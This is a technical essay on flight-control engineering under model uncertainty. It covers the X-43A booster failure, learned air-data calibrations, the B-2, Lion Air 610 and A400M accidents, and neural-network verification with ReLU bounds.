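NASA built the X-43A to test a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in a supersonic stream of air. The unmanned vehicle was 12 feet long and rode on the front of a booster adapted from the air-launched Pegasus rocket. NASA designed it using conventional analysis, with linear models, a nonlinear simulation and a required gain margin of 6 dB, and used no machine learning.

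A B-52 released the first X-43A over the Pacific on 2 June 2001. According to the X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003), the booster ignited about five seconds after release and began to pitch up at eight seconds. At 11.5 seconds it started rolling from side to side 2.5 times a second, with each swing larger than the last. After about four swings, the rudder actuator stalled under the load. The booster slewed more than 8 degrees sideways, its fins broke off, and range control ended the flight 48.6 seconds after release.

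The booster was flying in conditions that Pegasus had not experienced. At Mach 1 its dynamic pressure was 650 pounds per square foot, compared with about 300 on a typical Pegasus flight. In a loop with fixed gains, that difference alone would raise the loop gain by 6.7 dB. Marshall, Corpening and Sherrill, in *A Chief Engineer's View of the NASA X-43A Scramjet Flight Test*, explain that a standard launch would have made the booster too fast for a Mach 7 test, so the project launched it lower and slower to shed the extra energy. (The board instead attributed the trajectory to weight limits on the B-52.)

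Before the flight, engineers had predicted a gain margin of 8 dB in roll. The board found that several models behind this figure were wrong:

- The model of the fin actuators misrepresented some electronic and mechanical parts and made the system too stiff.
- In the aerodynamic model, engineers had made a mistake when entering wind-tunnel data, had misread other results because they had too few of them, and had left out changes to the vehicle's outer shape from its heat protection.
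- Engineers had varied the uncertain parameters too little in the aerodynamics, the actuators and the control system.

The board said that errors in the mass properties contributed less, although NASA later listed a wrong prediction of roll inertia among the reasons for the overestimated margins.

Correcting the models reduced the predicted roll margin from 8 dB to less than 2 dB, but the model was still stable. The board could reproduce the accident only by including all the corrections and also varying the uncertain parameters. Engineers who corrected one error or varied one parameter at a time would not have found the failure.

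The board identified excessive control-system gain as the main cause of the growing oscillation. With the original models, an optimiser would have calculated a gain margin of 8 dB against a requirement of 6 dB, and could have raised the gain by 2 dB to improve its score. The corrected model would then have been unstable even with its parameters at their nominal values.

There had been a warning in March 1999, when a Pegasus carrying a satellite called WIRE swung widely in roll, yaw and pitch as it passed through the speed of sound, then recovered and reached orbit. Engineers improved the autopilot and the models, and later Pegasus flights succeeded. But those flights were all at the usual high altitude, so they were poor evidence that a launch at twice the dynamic pressure would succeed.

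Peebles's *Learning from Experience* describes how the project accepted the new trajectory. Managers decided to rely on the existing Pegasus data and wind-tunnel model wherever they could. The team tested that model with an X-43A attached, interpolated linearly between the results, and saw no problem. It put far more effort into the high-speed separation of the X-43A from its booster, which nobody had tried before, than into the booster itself, which the engineers trusted because it was familiar.

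### What NASA changed

NASA withheld the chapters with the board's recommendations from the public report because they are subject to export controls, but Marshall and colleagues describe the project's response, which started from those recommendations. The team updated the aerodynamic and actuator models, drawing on 11 new rounds of wind-tunnel tests. It fitted a second motor to each fin actuator, built independent simulations of the boost and the separation, and brought in outside reviewers. Reubush, Nguyen and Rausch add in *Review of X-43A Return to Flight Activities and Current Status* that the team replaced its uncertainty models with deliberately conservative ones.

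The project also removed much of the shift by taking about 3,400 pounds of propellant out of the booster. This allowed a launch at the usual Pegasus altitude of 40,000 feet and brought the dynamic pressure back towards familiar values. The second flight succeeded on 27 March 2004. Because the team had changed the trajectory, the hardware and the models together, the success doesn't show how much each change contributed.

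Engineers can take the same approach with learned gains. If the gains were tuned for centres of gravity up to 30 per cent, engineers can forbid loadings beyond that until they have tested the gains there. Limiting the loading doesn't help with ice on the wing.

### Comparing flight with prediction

The most direct way to detect shift is to make a known control movement in flight and compare the response with the predicted one. The second X-43A performed such manoeuvres during its descent. The crew of an ordinary aircraft can start at a moderate speed, compare the responses, and go faster only if they match. A booster that passes through the speed of sound seconds after ignition cannot hold a moderate speed while its responses are checked.

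Noise makes the comparison harder. Suppose one manoeuvre in the pitch loop measures the elevator's effectiveness with a standard error of 5 per cent, and the engineers raise an alarm when the measurement is at least three standard errors from the expected value. False alarms then occur in about one manoeuvre in 370. But if ice reduces the effectiveness by 10 per cent, a single manoeuvre has only a 16 per cent chance of revealing it. Averaging four manoeuvres raises the chance to 84 per cent, but ice may keep building up while the crew performs them. An error in the airspeed reading could also look like a change in the elevator's effectiveness, and averaging would not remove it.

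Feedback can hide the change as well. Suppose the loop gain for slow movements is 10, so the aircraft reaches 10/11, or 91 per cent, of the commanded pitch rate. If the real elevator is twice as effective as the modelled one, the loop gain is 20 and the aircraft reaches 95 per cent. The pilot would hardly notice the difference, but the gain margin has fallen by 6 dB. The elevator moves only about half as far as predicted, so engineers need to compare the control movements as well as the aircraft's motion.

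A match at one flight condition is also weak evidence of a match at another, and a mismatch doesn't show what caused it. On the second X-43A flight, the vehicle took longer than predicted to reach its test angle of attack after separation. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to a probable error in the calculated pitching moment. They also report small oscillations in angle of attack during the descent, and the team was still considering several explanations for them.

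Engineers can use the differences to correct the model. In the parafoil study, Hewing and colleagues trained neural networks to correct an idealised model of how the craft and its flight software behaved together. The correction reduced the remaining error and stayed valid over a wider region than alternative methods. Because such a model includes the controller, retuning the controller can make the model out of date. Engineers can limit this by changing the gains in small steps and collecting new flight data after each step.

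Sanghvi and colleagues recently compared simulation with flight. Their full method, TACO, uses a neural network to predict how a set of gains will perform over the next second of the trajectory, and chooses new gains twice a second. They trained the network entirely in simulation and tested it on a real Crazyflie, a small research quadrotor. The real vehicle was less agile than the simulated one and changed its attitude quite differently. Even so, the method's average tracking error was 5 centimetres lower than with hand-tuned gains, mostly because it held altitude better. A large gap in the dynamics therefore doesn't always ruin a learned result, but this was one small vehicle, and average tracking error doesn't measure stability margins.

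### Uncertainty away from the data

A Gaussian process's predictions become less certain away from past trials, so engineers can use that uncertainty to spot unfamiliar conditions, but only in variables the model takes as inputs. The pitch-loop search did not include loading or ice as inputs, so its model would still predict a cost of 1.65 ± 0.09 for an overloaded aircraft with ice on its wing.

If the engineers do add loading as an input, the uncertainty that serves as a warning still can't exceed the assumed standard deviation of 0.5. Far from all the trials, the prediction returns to the assumed average of 2.0, so a true cost of 5.0 at an extreme loading would be six standard deviations away. Schoellig and colleagues note that these error estimates assume a Gaussian prior and independent noise. Gusts within one flight are seldom independent. The researchers also warn that Bayesian regression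 with fixed basis functions becomes overconfident when those functions are wrong. If engineers fit a straight line to the lift curve, for example, more data will make the slope look very certain, but the line can't represent a stall.

Many neural networks do not estimate their own uncertainty. When Sanghvi and colleagues repeated their cross-test with gains chosen by the TACO network, the gains for the extra-fast trajectory gave an error of 0.34 metres on that trajectory, more than the 0.31 metres from the gains for the fast one. The extra-fast trajectory was at the edge of the training data, but the network gave no warning. Distance from the training data also does not reliably predict large errors. On looping curves of a type absent from that data, TACO's average error was 0.11 metres, slightly lower than the 0.12 metres from the best fixed gains for each curve.

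### Conformal prediction under shift

Conformal prediction gets an error bound from past errors without assuming that they follow a normal distribution. Engineers take a finished model and n new manoeuvres, record the size of each prediction error, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. To cover a fraction 1 − α of future cases, they use the error at position

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

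With 99 manoeuvres and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.4 degrees per second, the engineers report each new prediction of pitch rate as ±0.4, and the true value should fall within that range at least 90 per cent of the time.

The guarantee requires the new manoeuvre to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the hundred errors is equally likely. The new error then has at least a 90 per cent chance of ranking among the 90 smallest. Shift breaks this condition. If the errors are normally distributed around zero and ice adds 0.5 degrees per second to each new error, the same interval covers only 34 per cent of cases. Exchangeability can also fail without ice. If all 99 manoeuvres came from one flight, they share one loading and one day's weather, and the next flight may differ in both.

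A weighted version of the method allows for a different mix of inputs in service. If heavy loadings will be three times as common in service as in the tests, the errors recorded at heavy loadings count three times as much. The engineers have to know that ratio, and they need some tests at every loading that will occur, because weighting can't make up for missing tests. The weights can't correct for ice, because ice changes the errors at a given loading.

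Another version adjusts the interval during use, widening it after each miss and narrowing it after each success. Over a long run, its miss rate approaches the chosen rate, even under shift. But it adjusts to a change only after a miss, and the misses may come close together, leaving little time to adjust in flight. The X-43A's rudder actuator stalled about a second and a half after the aircraft began to oscillate.

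### Wider uncertainty ranges

Engineers can also prepare for shift by widening the ranges of the uncertain parameters before clearance. In the pitch loop, allowing the elevator to be 25 per cent more effective than expected reduces the gain margin by 1.9 dB, and allowing 60 per cent reduces it by 4.1 dB. The designer must then lower the gain and accept worse tracking, or show that the extreme cases can't occur.

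Before the second X-43A flight, the team simulated the vehicle's separation using conservative ranges, and had to judge whether the resulting failures were acceptable. Reubush and colleagues report that 97 per cent of the simulated separations succeeded and that the vehicle struck its adapter in fewer than 1 per cent. The team went ahead with the flight, a decision that is easier to justify for an unmanned experiment than for an airliner.

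Adding margin to the hardware can introduce new faults. The stronger fin actuators needed new electronics, and Peebles reports that electrical noise made an actuator lock up during a cold test. The fault delayed the second flight by six months. Peebles adds that the original actuators would have been strong enough with the launch back at its normal altitude.

The most serious limit of widening uncertainty ranges is that engineers can do it only for the uncertainties they have listed. *The X-43A Six Degree of Freedom Monte Carlo Analysis* (Baumann, Bahm and colleagues) describes a final analysis with 286 uncertainties. The team ran 1,600 simulations before the second flight because it had found that running more hardly changed the extreme values. The vehicle still went outside the predicted bounds in several instances in flight.

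Chance is unlikely to explain a flight measurement outside the range of all 1,600 simulation runs. If the flight had been one more random draw from the same simulation, the probability of this happening for any given measurement would have been only 2 in 1,601. The simulation may instead have left out something that affected the flight. Marshall and colleagues suspected that a pitching moment slowed the change in angle of attack after separation. They report that the uncertainty model for that phase didn't cover this moment, so more runs would not have predicted the delay.

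The X-43A still reached the right angle of attack before its engine test began. Baumann and colleagues credit the preflight analysis with making the control laws robust enough to cope with the surprises, and they recommend testing beyond the modelled ranges for the same reason. Making the control laws robust to 286 listed uncertainties also gave them enough margin to handle some that nobody had listed. A search that tunes the gains until they barely pass at the edges of the modelled ranges would remove that margin.

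## Learned sensor calibration and how its errors reach the controls

Even with a sound model and a cleared gain schedule, the pitch loop can use the wrong gain if the measured airspeed is wrong, because the schedule sets the gain from that measurement. Airspeed is part of the air data, which also include altitude, angle of attack and sideslip (the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from the side). Onboard computers calculate these quantities from pressures and vane angles, using calibrations. Machine learning can fit the calibrations, and in some designs a learned function replaces the sensor altogether.

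### From pressure to airspeed

A pitot tube points forward and measures total pressure, P_t, the pressure of air brought to rest against it. Static ports, which are small holes in the side of the fuselage, measure the pressure of the surrounding air, P_s. At low speeds the difference between them is the dynamic pressure Q, so the airspeed is

V = √(2 × (P_t − P_s) / ρ)

The fuselage disturbs the air flowing past it, so the pressure at a static port differs from the pressure further away. Engineers call this difference position error. A very small error matters because Q is small compared with atmospheric pressure. At 100 metres per second near sea level, Q is 6,125 pascals, or about 6 per cent of it. If the port reads 1,164 pascals too high, an error of just over 1 per cent, the computed Q is 19 per cent low and the airspeed reads 90 metres per second. The altimeter uses the same port and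 reads 97 metres low.

Designers put the ports where the error is smallest and correct the rest in software. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the correction on the Boeing 737 MAX, which has a basic term, one for engine thrust and one for the effect of the ground. The computer also uses the angle of attack to calculate airspeed and altitude, so a faulty angle-of-attack sensor can corrupt airspeed and altitude as well as angle of attack.

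The angle-of-attack sensor is a small vane on the side of the nose that turns to line up with the local airflow. The nose bends the flow, so the vane may turn, say, 1.6 degrees for each degree of the aircraft's angle of attack. The calibration would divide by 1.6 and subtract any fixed offset.

### References for air data

Engineers need an independent reference to fit these corrections. Haering (1995), in *Airdata Measurement and Calibration*, introduces the usual ones:

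- In a tower fly-by, the aircraft passes a tower at a measured height, and engineers compare its altimeter with the pressure there.
- A trailing cone holds a long tube steady behind the aircraft, with static ports far enough back to avoid most of the disturbance.
- A pacer is a second aircraft with calibrated sensors that flies alongside.
- Ground radar can track the aircraft's position and speed.

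Satellite navigation provides a simpler check on airspeed. Suppose the aircraft flies at 100 metres per second, first with a 10 metre-per-second tailwind and then into the same wind. Its ground speeds are 110 and 90, which average 100. If the airspeed indicator reads 90 on both legs, it is 10 per cent low. But if the wind drops to 6 before the second leg, the average becomes 102, so engineers repeat the runs and often fly three or four headings. The runs need steady, level flight, so calibration in climbs and descents usually takes a trailing device or a pacer, which costs more.

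The references also have errors. In *Test of Trail Cone System to Calibrate Static Ports for Barometric Altimeters*, Shrager (1964) towed an experimental cone behind several aircraft. The cone's nominal error was about 12 feet at sea level and 30 feet at 30,000 feet. Because the air is thinner higher up, both figures correspond to a pressure error of roughly 40 pascals. At 100 metres per second near sea level, that would change the measured airspeed by less than half a per cent.

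Even a probe mounted on a long boom ahead of the nose, to keep it away from the fuselage's influence, needs calibration. In *Static Source Error Calibration of Nose Boom Mounted Air Data System*, Giez, Zöger and colleagues (2020) used a trailing cone to calibrate such a probe on an atmospheric research aircraft.

Engineers fit a curve to the differences between sensor and reference readings, usually as a function of Mach number and angle of attack. If a learning algorithm only chooses the curve's coefficients, engineers can still plot it and check it at conditions left out of the fit.

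### A 10 per cent error in the pitch loop

Because the schedule divides by the computed Q, an airspeed reading that is 10 per cent low makes the pitch loop's gain 23 per cent too high, which reduces the margin by 1.8 dB. A loop that met the 6 dB requirement exactly would have 4.2 dB left. The table compares this with other airspeed errors.

| Airspeed reading | Computed Q | Scheduled gain | Change in gain margin |
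|---|---|---|---|
| 20% low | 36% low | 56% high | −3.9 dB |
| 10% low | 19% low | 23% high | −1.8 dB |
| 5% low | 10% low | 11% high | −0.9 dB |
| 5% high | 10% high | 9% low | +0.8 dB |
| 10% high | 21% high | 17% low | +1.7 dB |

An airspeed reading 29 per cent low would use up the whole 6 dB margin, but other errors use the same margin. An elevator 60 per cent more effective than expected uses 4.1 dB, and an airspeed error that uses another 1.8 dB leaves only 0.1 dB. A high airspeed reading makes the loop sluggish, which is safer for stability, but the pilot then believes the aircraft is flying faster than it is and may let it slow towards a stall.

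Tuning the gains in flight can hide a calibration error. Suppose the airspeed reads 10 per cent high during the tuning flights. The schedule makes K 17 per cent too low, so the search raises K_ref by 21 per cent to compensate, and the aircraft flies well. When a technician later corrects the airspeed error, the loop gain rises to 21 per cent above its tuned value and the margin falls by 1.7 dB. Engineers therefore have to clear the gains and the calibration together, and check the gains again when either one changes.

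### Networks that read flush ports

Some aircraft can't carry a probe that sticks out, because it may melt at hypersonic speed or be too heavy for a small drone. A flush air-data system instead measures pressure at several holes in the nose. As the nose pitches up, the pressure rises at the lower holes and falls at the upper ones, and software calculates the air data from these pressures.

NASA flew a system of this kind on a modified F-18, the High Alpha Research Vehicle. Its software used a formula to predict the pressure at each port, and adjusted its air data estimates until the predictions matched the measured pressures as closely as possible across all the ports. To calibrate the system, engineers built a reference from two wingtip booms, inertial measurements, radar tracking and weather analysis, because no single instrument was accurate enough at extreme angles of attack.

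The method solves for four unknowns: angle of attack, sideslip, dynamic pressure and static pressure. It needs only a subset of the nine ports, which together give five more readings than there are unknowns. If one port is blocked, no set of air data fits all nine pressures, and a statistical test on the mismatch detects the fault.

Rohloff, Whitmore and Catton published a neural-network method for the same task in 1998. A network can learn the relation between pressures and air data from examples, including effects that a simple formula for the nose leaves out. But a network that calculates angle of attack directly from nine pressures doesn't calculate an expected pressure for each port, so there is nothing to compare with the measured pressures to detect a fault. Designers have to add a separate fault check, and Rohloff and Whitmore published a fault-tolerant version a year later.

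Networks can also save memory. *Fault-Tolerant Procedures for Air Data Elaboration* deals with probes whose wind-tunnel tables were hard to fit into the flight-control computers. It uses one network for Mach number and another for static pressure, both built from layers of 20 neurons. For example, a network with three inputs, two such layers and one output has 521 adjustable numbers, while a table with 20 values for each of three inputs has 8,000 entries. However, an engineer can compare a single table entry with the wind-tunnel result, but can't check the network's numbers one by one because none of them has a meaning on its own.

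On small drones, the attraction is mostly lower weight and cost. *Neural-network-based flush air data sensing system demonstrated on a mini air vehicle* describes a system with port positions chosen by computing the airflow and a network trained and tested in a wind tunnel. The system cut instrument weight by 80 per cent and cost by 97 per cent. A wind tunnel gives good reference values, but it can't reproduce every gust, attitude and power setting the vehicle will meet outdoors.

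*Learning-based Air Data System for Safe and Efficient Control* uses raw flight data for training instead. Rotor wash and flow around small structures complicate the aerodynamics of small drones, so it is much easier for developers to collect flight data than to model the air. The training data come from real conditions, but the reference values come from whatever sensor the drone carried.

### Virtual sensors

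A virtual sensor estimates a quantity from other measurements instead of measuring it directly. The simplest estimate of angle of attack, which holds in still air with the wings level, is the pitch attitude minus the climb angle. If the nose points 5 degrees up and the aircraft climbs at 2 degrees, the angle of attack is 3 degrees. At an airspeed of 100 metres per second, an upward gust of 2 metres per second would add 1.1 degrees before the pitch attitude or climb angle had time to change, so the estimate also has to use accelerations and rotation rates.

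Lerro, Battipede and colleagues at the Politecnico di Torino trained a neural network to estimate angle of attack and sideslip from signals an aircraft already has, such as airspeed, attitude and acceleration. The complete system, Smart-ADAHRS, needs fewer external sensors and could check the ones that remain.

Working with simulated airliner data, the Turin group chose training manoeuvres that excited all the aircraft's natural motions and collected separate manoeuvres for testing. Splitting one long recording at random would have put almost identical moments in both sets. The group then flew the system on an ultralight aircraft and compared the flight results with simulation. Brandl, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the same system, found that the system's uncertainty was higher with flight data than with simulated data. An error figure from simulation should therefore not be used in a clearance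 analysis as if it came from flight.

Brandl also criticises the common practice of summarising such a sensor by its mean error. Positive and negative errors cancel in a mean, and even the mean absolute error can mislead. Suppose the error is 0.2 degrees for 95 per cent of a flight and 4 degrees for the other 5 per cent, when the pilot manoeuvres hard. The mean absolute error is 0.39 degrees, which looks excellent, but the control law needs the angle of attack most during those hard manoeuvres, when the estimate is worst. Engineers would learn more from the largest error in each type of manoeuvre and how long it lasted.

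Errors in a virtual sensor's inputs also affect its output. Lift is roughly proportional to Q multiplied by the angle of attack, measured from the angle that gives no lift. An estimator that relies on this relation divides the measured lift by Q to find the angle. If the true angle is 4 degrees and the airspeed reads 10 per cent low, the calculated Q is 0.81 of its true value, because Q depends on the square of airspeed, and the estimate is 4/0.81, or 4.9 degrees. If the aircraft carries a heavier load than the software assumes, the software multiplies the measured acceleration by too small a mass, so it underestimates the lift and the angle. A neural network may weigh its inputs differently, but if it has learned to rely on airspeed, some of the airspeed error will appear in its estimate.

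### Gyroscopes and accelerometers

A simple calibration for the pitch-rate gyroscope has two numbers:

measured rate = (1 + s) × true rate + b

A scale error s of +5 per cent raises the loop gain by 5 per cent, which reduces the gain margin by 0.4 dB. A bias b of 0.5 degrees per second does not change the margins but makes the nose drift. If the loop gain for slow movements is 10, the drift is 10/11 of the bias, about 0.45 degrees per second, until the pilot corrects it.

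Both errors change with temperature, vibration and age. In a learned calibration, a network takes the most recent raw readings, and perhaps the temperature, and outputs a correction. Engineers can get good reference values on the ground by mounting the sensor on a turntable that rotates at a known rate, which makes this calibration easier to verify than one for air data. But the turntable doesn't reproduce the airframe's vibration.

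A network trained to minimise average error may learn to smooth the signal, because smoothing removes noise. Smoothing usually adds delay. A delay of 50 milliseconds would reduce the pitch loop's phase margin by about 9 degrees at a crossover of 3 radians per second, and the average error might still fall. The team should therefore measure the delay separately, by feeding the network oscillations of known frequency.

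### Three sensors with one calibration

Aircraft carry several copies of important sensors, and the computer compares their readings. If three airspeed sensors read 100, 101 and 90, it can use the middle value, 100, so one bad sensor does no harm. This works when the sensors fail independently. If each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a large error on a flight, the chance that at least two have large errors on the same flight is about 3 in 100 million.

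A shared calibration error violates the assumption that the channels fail independently. If all three channels use the same correction and it makes them read 10 per cent low in some condition, they all read 90 when the true value is 100, and the computer finds no disagreement. Even if the chance of such an error were only 1 in 100,000 per flight, it would be over 300 times as likely as two independent failures.

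Conventional calibrations can share errors too, since one flight-test campaign may supply the correction for a whole fleet. A learned calibration adds two more possible sources of shared error, the training set and the network itself, which engineers may copy into every channel. Training three networks from different random starting points makes them differ somewhat, but all three would still learn an error in the reference data.

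A channel that works differently gives more protection. *Verification in Relevant Environment of a Physics-Based Synthetic Sensor* concerns an estimator built on physical relations, which could be used alongside a trained network or an ordinary vane. Engineers would still have to trace every input, because an estimator that uses airspeed corrected with the vane's reading isn't independent of the vane.

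### A network trained on the sensor it corrects

Suppose a vane read 2 degrees high on every training flight, and a network learned to reproduce its readings from other signals with a typical scatter of 0.3 degrees. If engineers test the network on new flights using the same vane as the reference, they will measure an error of 0.3 degrees when the real error is about 2 degrees. More flights would make the 0.3-degree estimate more precise but would not reveal the 2-degree offset.

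Pooling data from many aircraft removes part of this problem. If each aircraft's vane has its own random bias of about 0.5 degrees, the average bias over 25 aircraft is about 0.1 degrees. But the vanes sit at the same place on the same type of fuselage, so pooling does not reduce an error in their shared correction for how the fuselage bends the airflow.

Unreliable references do occur in practice. In NASA's HiMAT programme, which flew a small, highly manoeuvrable research aircraft, engineers obtained most of the air-data calibration on flights when the pressure sensors were not working accurately. A training program that receives only a file of readings and reference values can't allow for such a fault the way people who know about it can.

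A learned sensor model is harder to check when the physical sensor is removed after training. In *Big data, AI and flight testing*, the Dutch aerospace laboratory Royal NLR proposes building models from a tiltrotor's test flights and using them as virtual sensors in normal service, when some of the test instruments may no longer be aboard. This is a sensible way to save equipment, but once an instrument is removed, nobody can compare the model's estimate with a measurement unless the operator refits the instrument from time to time.

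The remedy is to test the learned output from end to end against a traditional reference (a trailing cone, satellite speed runs or a pacer aircraft). Engineers need to keep those results out of training. The three accidents described next did not involve machine learning, but in each, ground checks failed to catch wrong or missing calibration data.

### Guam, 2008: calibrated while wet

On 23 February 2008 an American B-2 bomber crashed on take-off from Guam. *The Unknown Known* (O'Connor and Lloyd, 2009), a NASA safety briefing based on the Air Force board's findings, describes the sequence. During preflight checks the crew got a message that the air-data system needed calibration. Technicians followed the published procedure, and three damp pressure sensors out of 24 received new corrections. Before take-off the crew switched on the sensor heaters, which dried the sensors and made the new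 corrections wrong.

The airspeed display read 12 knots too high, so the aircraft lifted off at too low a speed. The flight computers then calculated a negative angle of attack, as if the nose were too low, and pitched the aircraft 30 degrees up, causing it to stall. Both pilots ejected, and the Air Force lost an aircraft worth $1.4 billion.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-2 Felled By Sensor Problem* reports that the three damp sensors disagreed with the other 21. Comparing the sensors had therefore revealed the problem, but the calibration then made them agree and removed the only sign of the moisture. *Don't let lessons learned become lessons lost* (Hague, 2009), an account by a maintenance officer who was there, confirms that the technician did everything the manual required and that the diagnostics passed.

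Two checks would have caught the error. The first was to run the heaters before deciding whether the sensors needed calibrating. Some technicians had done this on an earlier deployment, but nobody added it to the manual. The Air Force has since made it compulsory, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults computer in Guam B-2 crash*. The second was to compare the altimeter with the airfield's known height after the heaters came on. The altimeter was off by 136 feet, but no sign on the runway showed the crew the correct height. That error corresponds to about 500 pascals of static pressure, which would make the airspeed read roughly 12 knots high at 120 knots. This is only a rough estimate because the B-2 combines readings from many ports, but it shows that an altitude check can also reveal airspeed errors.

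The altitude check would be just as easy with a learned calibration, because it uses only the final reading. The learned system could even help if it compared each new correction with past ones and flagged three sensors that all needed large changes on a humid morning. Tracing the fault would be harder, because retraining a network can change every number in it, whereas investigators in this case could find three changed corrections. A system that recalibrated itself would be worse still, since it could learn the error caused by moisture as a normal offset with no technician there to question it.

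The calibration was already poorly understood. O'Connor and Lloyd report that maintainers regarded it as a harmless adjustment to the altimeter, and that the board had to consult engineers who had left the B-2 programme more than ten years earlier.

### Lion Air 610, 2018: both halves of a sensor agreed

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, engineers had replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor. Investigators found that the replacement was off by 21 degrees and that nobody had detected the error (Keneally, 2019, *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*).

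KNKT found that the old sensor had an intermittent break in its circuit that depended on temperature. The aircraft's computers monitor those circuits, and the faulty data led to warning flags on the captain's display. The new sensor's wiring was sound but its zero point was wrong, which the circuit monitor could not detect.

Each sensor contains two resolvers, devices that measure the vane's angle separately. A repair shop in Florida had replaced the vane and calibrated both resolvers in 2017. Investigators later watched a technician there use a test meter with a "relative" mode, which subtracts a stored offset from every reading. They demonstrated that this mode could put the same 25-degree error into both resolvers and that the sensor would still pass its calibration and return-to-service tests. KNKT treats this as only a possible explanation of the 21-degree error, because the sensor was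 never recovered. Comparing the two resolvers could not have exposed the error, because the same meter was used to set both.

In flight, the false angle reached the controls through MCAS, a function that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. MCAS used the vane on one side only and activated repeatedly. The crew of the previous flight had faced the same problem and switched off the electric tail trim. They landed safely after about 96 minutes with the stall warning active.

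The installation test in Boeing's maintenance manual would have caught the 21-degree bias. The mechanic holds the vane at its zero mark and its two end stops and reads the angle from a computer. Each reading must match the vane's position to within 5 degrees. When investigators installed a sensor with a deliberate error of about 33 degrees, the display showed −31.9 at the zero mark. A 21-degree error would also have far exceeded the limit. The engineer told the captain of the previous flight that the new sensor had been tested, but the sensor should have failed a test done as the manual describes.

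Comparing the reading with that of the right-hand vane would also have exposed the error. The aircraft was supposed to show a warning when the two sides differed by 10 degrees for 10 seconds, but because of a software mistake the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing did not consider the warning necessary for safe flight.

A learned calibration would have made the installation test harder if it used airspeed, Mach number and acceleration as well as the vane angle. The test would have put it in a condition absent from its training data, a stationary aircraft with its vane turned 100 degrees, so its output would have meant little. The designers would have had to keep the raw angle available so that mechanics could check the sensor's reading before it entered the network. A calibration that used only the vane angle would not have made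 the test harder.

A virtual sensor could have made the error easier to find in flight, because an estimate of 3 degrees from attitude and flight path would have conflicted with the vane's reading of 24 degrees. The estimator must use neither the vane nor the airspeed that the vane helps to correct. A network retrained on that vane's readings would learn the 21-degree error.

### Seville, 2015: calibration data erased

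On 9 May 2015 an Airbus A400M military transport crashed near Seville on a pre-delivery test flight, killing four of the six people aboard. The affected data were for the engines, not the air-data system. Airbus, quoted by Tech Monitor, described the preliminary findings of CITAAM, the Spanish military accident investigators. They found that after lift-off the power of engines 1, 2 and 3 froze and those engines stopped responding normally to the crew, while engine 4 still responded to its throttle.

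Reuters' *A400M probe focuses on impact of accidental data wipe* identified the missing files as "torque calibration parameters", which are unique to each engine and which the engine's computer needs in order to work. Workers had apparently erased them by accident while installing software. The final military report is confidential, but Reuters' *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* cites extracts that confirm the data loss, and reports that Airbus knew of the vulnerability before the accident.

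In the A400M crash, the pilots' first warning came at 400 feet above the ground, according to a safety document seen by Reuters and quoted on a pilots' forum in *Missing calibration parameters on 3 engines, detected after getting airborne*. A check for the calibration files before engine start would have kept the aircraft on the ground. Ten days after the crash, Airbus told operators to make a one-time check of every engine's control unit, Engineering News' *A400M crash* reports.

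A computer can easily check a learned calibration for missing data by calculating a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file, and comparing it with the value recorded at release. An empty file would fail this check. The recorded value has to be specific to the individual engine or sensor, because otherwise a complete file for the wrong one would pass.

Wrong contents are harder to notice by eye in a network than in a simple scale factor. A technician can see that 0 or 10 is wrong for a scale factor that should be near 1, but a network's internal numbers give no such clue, and a network from the wrong software version may still produce believable readings. Engineers can instead store a few test inputs with their expected outputs, run them after every installation, and prevent the control computer from starting if any output differs. Passing this test shows that the intended network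 is installed, but its calibration could still be wrong.

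## Checking a learned function that runs in flight

A few stored test inputs can confirm that the intended network is aboard, but not how it will behave on the many other inputs it will receive in service. *DeepSafe* (2017) points out that developers train and test neural networks on finite sets of inputs and then expect them to behave well on new ones. If a learned calibration or gain schedule stays fixed in flight, engineers can try to prove a limit on its output for every input in a stated range, much as mu analysis covers a range of uncertain parameters. For a controller that keeps learning, they have to rely more on checks that run during the flight.

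### A proof for two neurons

Suppose a small network adjusts the pitch loop's gain. It receives airspeed V, from 80 to 120 metres per second, and angle of attack α, from 0 to 10 degrees. These ranges form the input box, the set of inputs that the proof has to cover. The software first scales both inputs to run from −1 to +1:

x₁ = (V − 100) / 20

x₂ = (α − 5) / 5

Each of the network's two neurons combines the inputs and applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The output y is the sum of the two results:

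h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Here y is the number of decibels the network adds to the gain from the 1/Q schedule. If the loop has a 9 dB gain margin at the scheduled gain and must keep 6 dB, the engineers need to prove that y never exceeds 3.

They can start by carrying the ranges through the network one layer at a time. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound is above 3, so this attempt at a proof fails. The bound is pessimistic because h₁ reaches 2 only at an angle of attack of 10 degrees and h₂ only at 0 degrees, so they can't both be 2 at once.

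Splitting the box at 5 degrees gives a tighter bound. In the upper half, x₂ lies between 0 and 1, so h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ at most 1. In the lower half, h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ at most 2. In both halves y is at most 3, which completes the proof.

Engineers can also split the check into cases by which neurons are on and which are off. Within each case, the output is a linear function of the inputs.

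| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Output y | Highest value in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 2x₁ | 2 dB |
| Positive | Negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 dB |
| Negative | Positive | x₁ − x₂ | 2 dB |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 dB |

The network therefore never adds more than 2 dB. Both proofs cover every airspeed and angle in the box.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Two neurons give four combinations, and each additional neuron can double that number. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle for general-purpose solvers.

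The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid an intruder. Its design used a large lookup table, and developers proposed neural networks as a smaller replacement. Each prototype network had 300 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

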